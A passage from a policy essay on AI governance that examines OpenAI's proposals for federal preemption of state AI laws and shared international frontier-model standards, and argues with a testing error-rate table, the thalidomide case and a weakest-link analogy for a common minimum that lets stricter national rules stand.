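OpenAI wants Congress to turn these state laws into a national one. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. States converge on common safeguards, which Congress then adopts. Lehane adds that harmonization should not freeze the requirements.

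OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes states as "laboratories of democracy", but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* points out that the plan would override state law once the federal version exists. State experiments would then largely stop. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but California could no longer add a stricter rule after an accident. A federal minimum that states could exceed would let them keep that option, though developers would have some extra compliance work.

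### OpenAI's call for complementary standards

OpenAI takes a looser approach abroad. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for complementary national and international standards for frontier models. The United States would lead the work through its testing centre, CAISI, and build on the network of AI institutes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards would cover three subjects:

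- how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, including how much research AI already does without people inside a company;
- how people should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover tests before release as well as events in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). That would fill part of the gap in the US–China incident channel, whose founding texts don't define "incident".

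OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses" or require approval before release. Each government would decide whether and how to put them into its own law. The proposal is therefore closest to the recognition of test results. Countries would measure the same things in the same way but could respond to the results differently, or not at all.

Common measurements would be useful. If X and Z both reported the share of AI research that ran without human review, X could at least see that Z's developers were moving faster. But sharing a measurement doesn't oblige Z to act on it. OpenAI cited aviation as a field in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. But aviation authorities also turn away airlines from countries that don't meet the standards, and OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent.

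The company's leaders have gone further elsewhere. Lehane wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In July Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access would reward compliance, much like the export rules that Trager and colleagues suggest. This incentive would be stronger the more a country needs American models, so it would be weakest for China, which has its own.

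OpenAI would gain commercially if countries used common measurements but did not require approval, since it could reuse one set of tests in many countries and still decide when to release its models. The proposal also relies on CAISI and on institutes in ten allied or friendly countries, so it could produce recognition among them without affecting a Chinese licensee.

### When different rules make people safer

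Repeated testing can be useful because a second laboratory can catch what the first missed. Suppose every test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and X, Y and Z make their mistakes independently.

| Condition for release | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one shared test | 20% | 10% |
| Pass in all three countries | 0.8% | 27% |
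| Pass in any one of the three | 49% | 0.1% |

Having three different regimes is much safer than having one if a model must satisfy them all, but much more dangerous if satisfying any one is enough. Full mutual recognition creates the second situation, because a developer that fails in one country can try the others. Requiring three passes also helps only to the extent that the tests differ. If all three countries copied the same benchmark, a trick that worked in one would work in the others.

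Disagreement between regulators can be useful, as it was with the sedative thalidomide. West Germany allowed sales of the drug in 1957, and Britain followed in 1958. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. By the time the drug's makers began withdrawing it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, but very few of them were American. If the United States had been obliged to recognise the German or British decision, many more American babies would have been harmed.

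Different rules also let governments learn from each other. If one government tries a 60-day wait before release and another tries live monitoring, a third can see which catches more problems. A single worldwide rule would prevent that comparison. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case for several overlapping institutions, which could have different members for different problems and adapt without waiting for a treaty. The drawbacks it lists are gaps, incoherence, and governments turning to whichever forum suits them.

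The thalidomide case also shows the limit of the argument for diversity. Kelsey could protect Americans because the drug harmed only the patients who took it and their children. If a model in Z could start a pandemic, refusing to approve it in X would not protect people in X. Learning by comparison also works poorly when the first failure could be catastrophic everywhere.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem in 1983 with a round, low-lying island. Each resident builds the sea wall along one slice of the coast, and the lowest section determines whether the whole island floods. Frontier AI is only partly like this, because a stricter rule in X still reduces the chance that X's own developer causes an accident, so it is worth having even if Z does less. But beyond a certain point, X gains more from raising Z's standard than from raising its own.

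This is a strong argument for a common minimum on dangers that cross borders, such as loss of control, biological weapons and theft of a model's weights, but a weak one for forbidding stricter national rules. Harmonizing everything would spare developers some paperwork, but it would stop a country from reacting to a danger that the others had overlooked. Countries have little to gain from a common rule where the harm stays mostly within one country, or where governments mean different things by safety.

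A common minimum still requires Z to agree, either willingly or under trade pressure, and bargaining could set it very low. In that case, X and Y may do better to set a stricter minimum between themselves and recognise only each other's tests, with audits and the right to suspend recognition.
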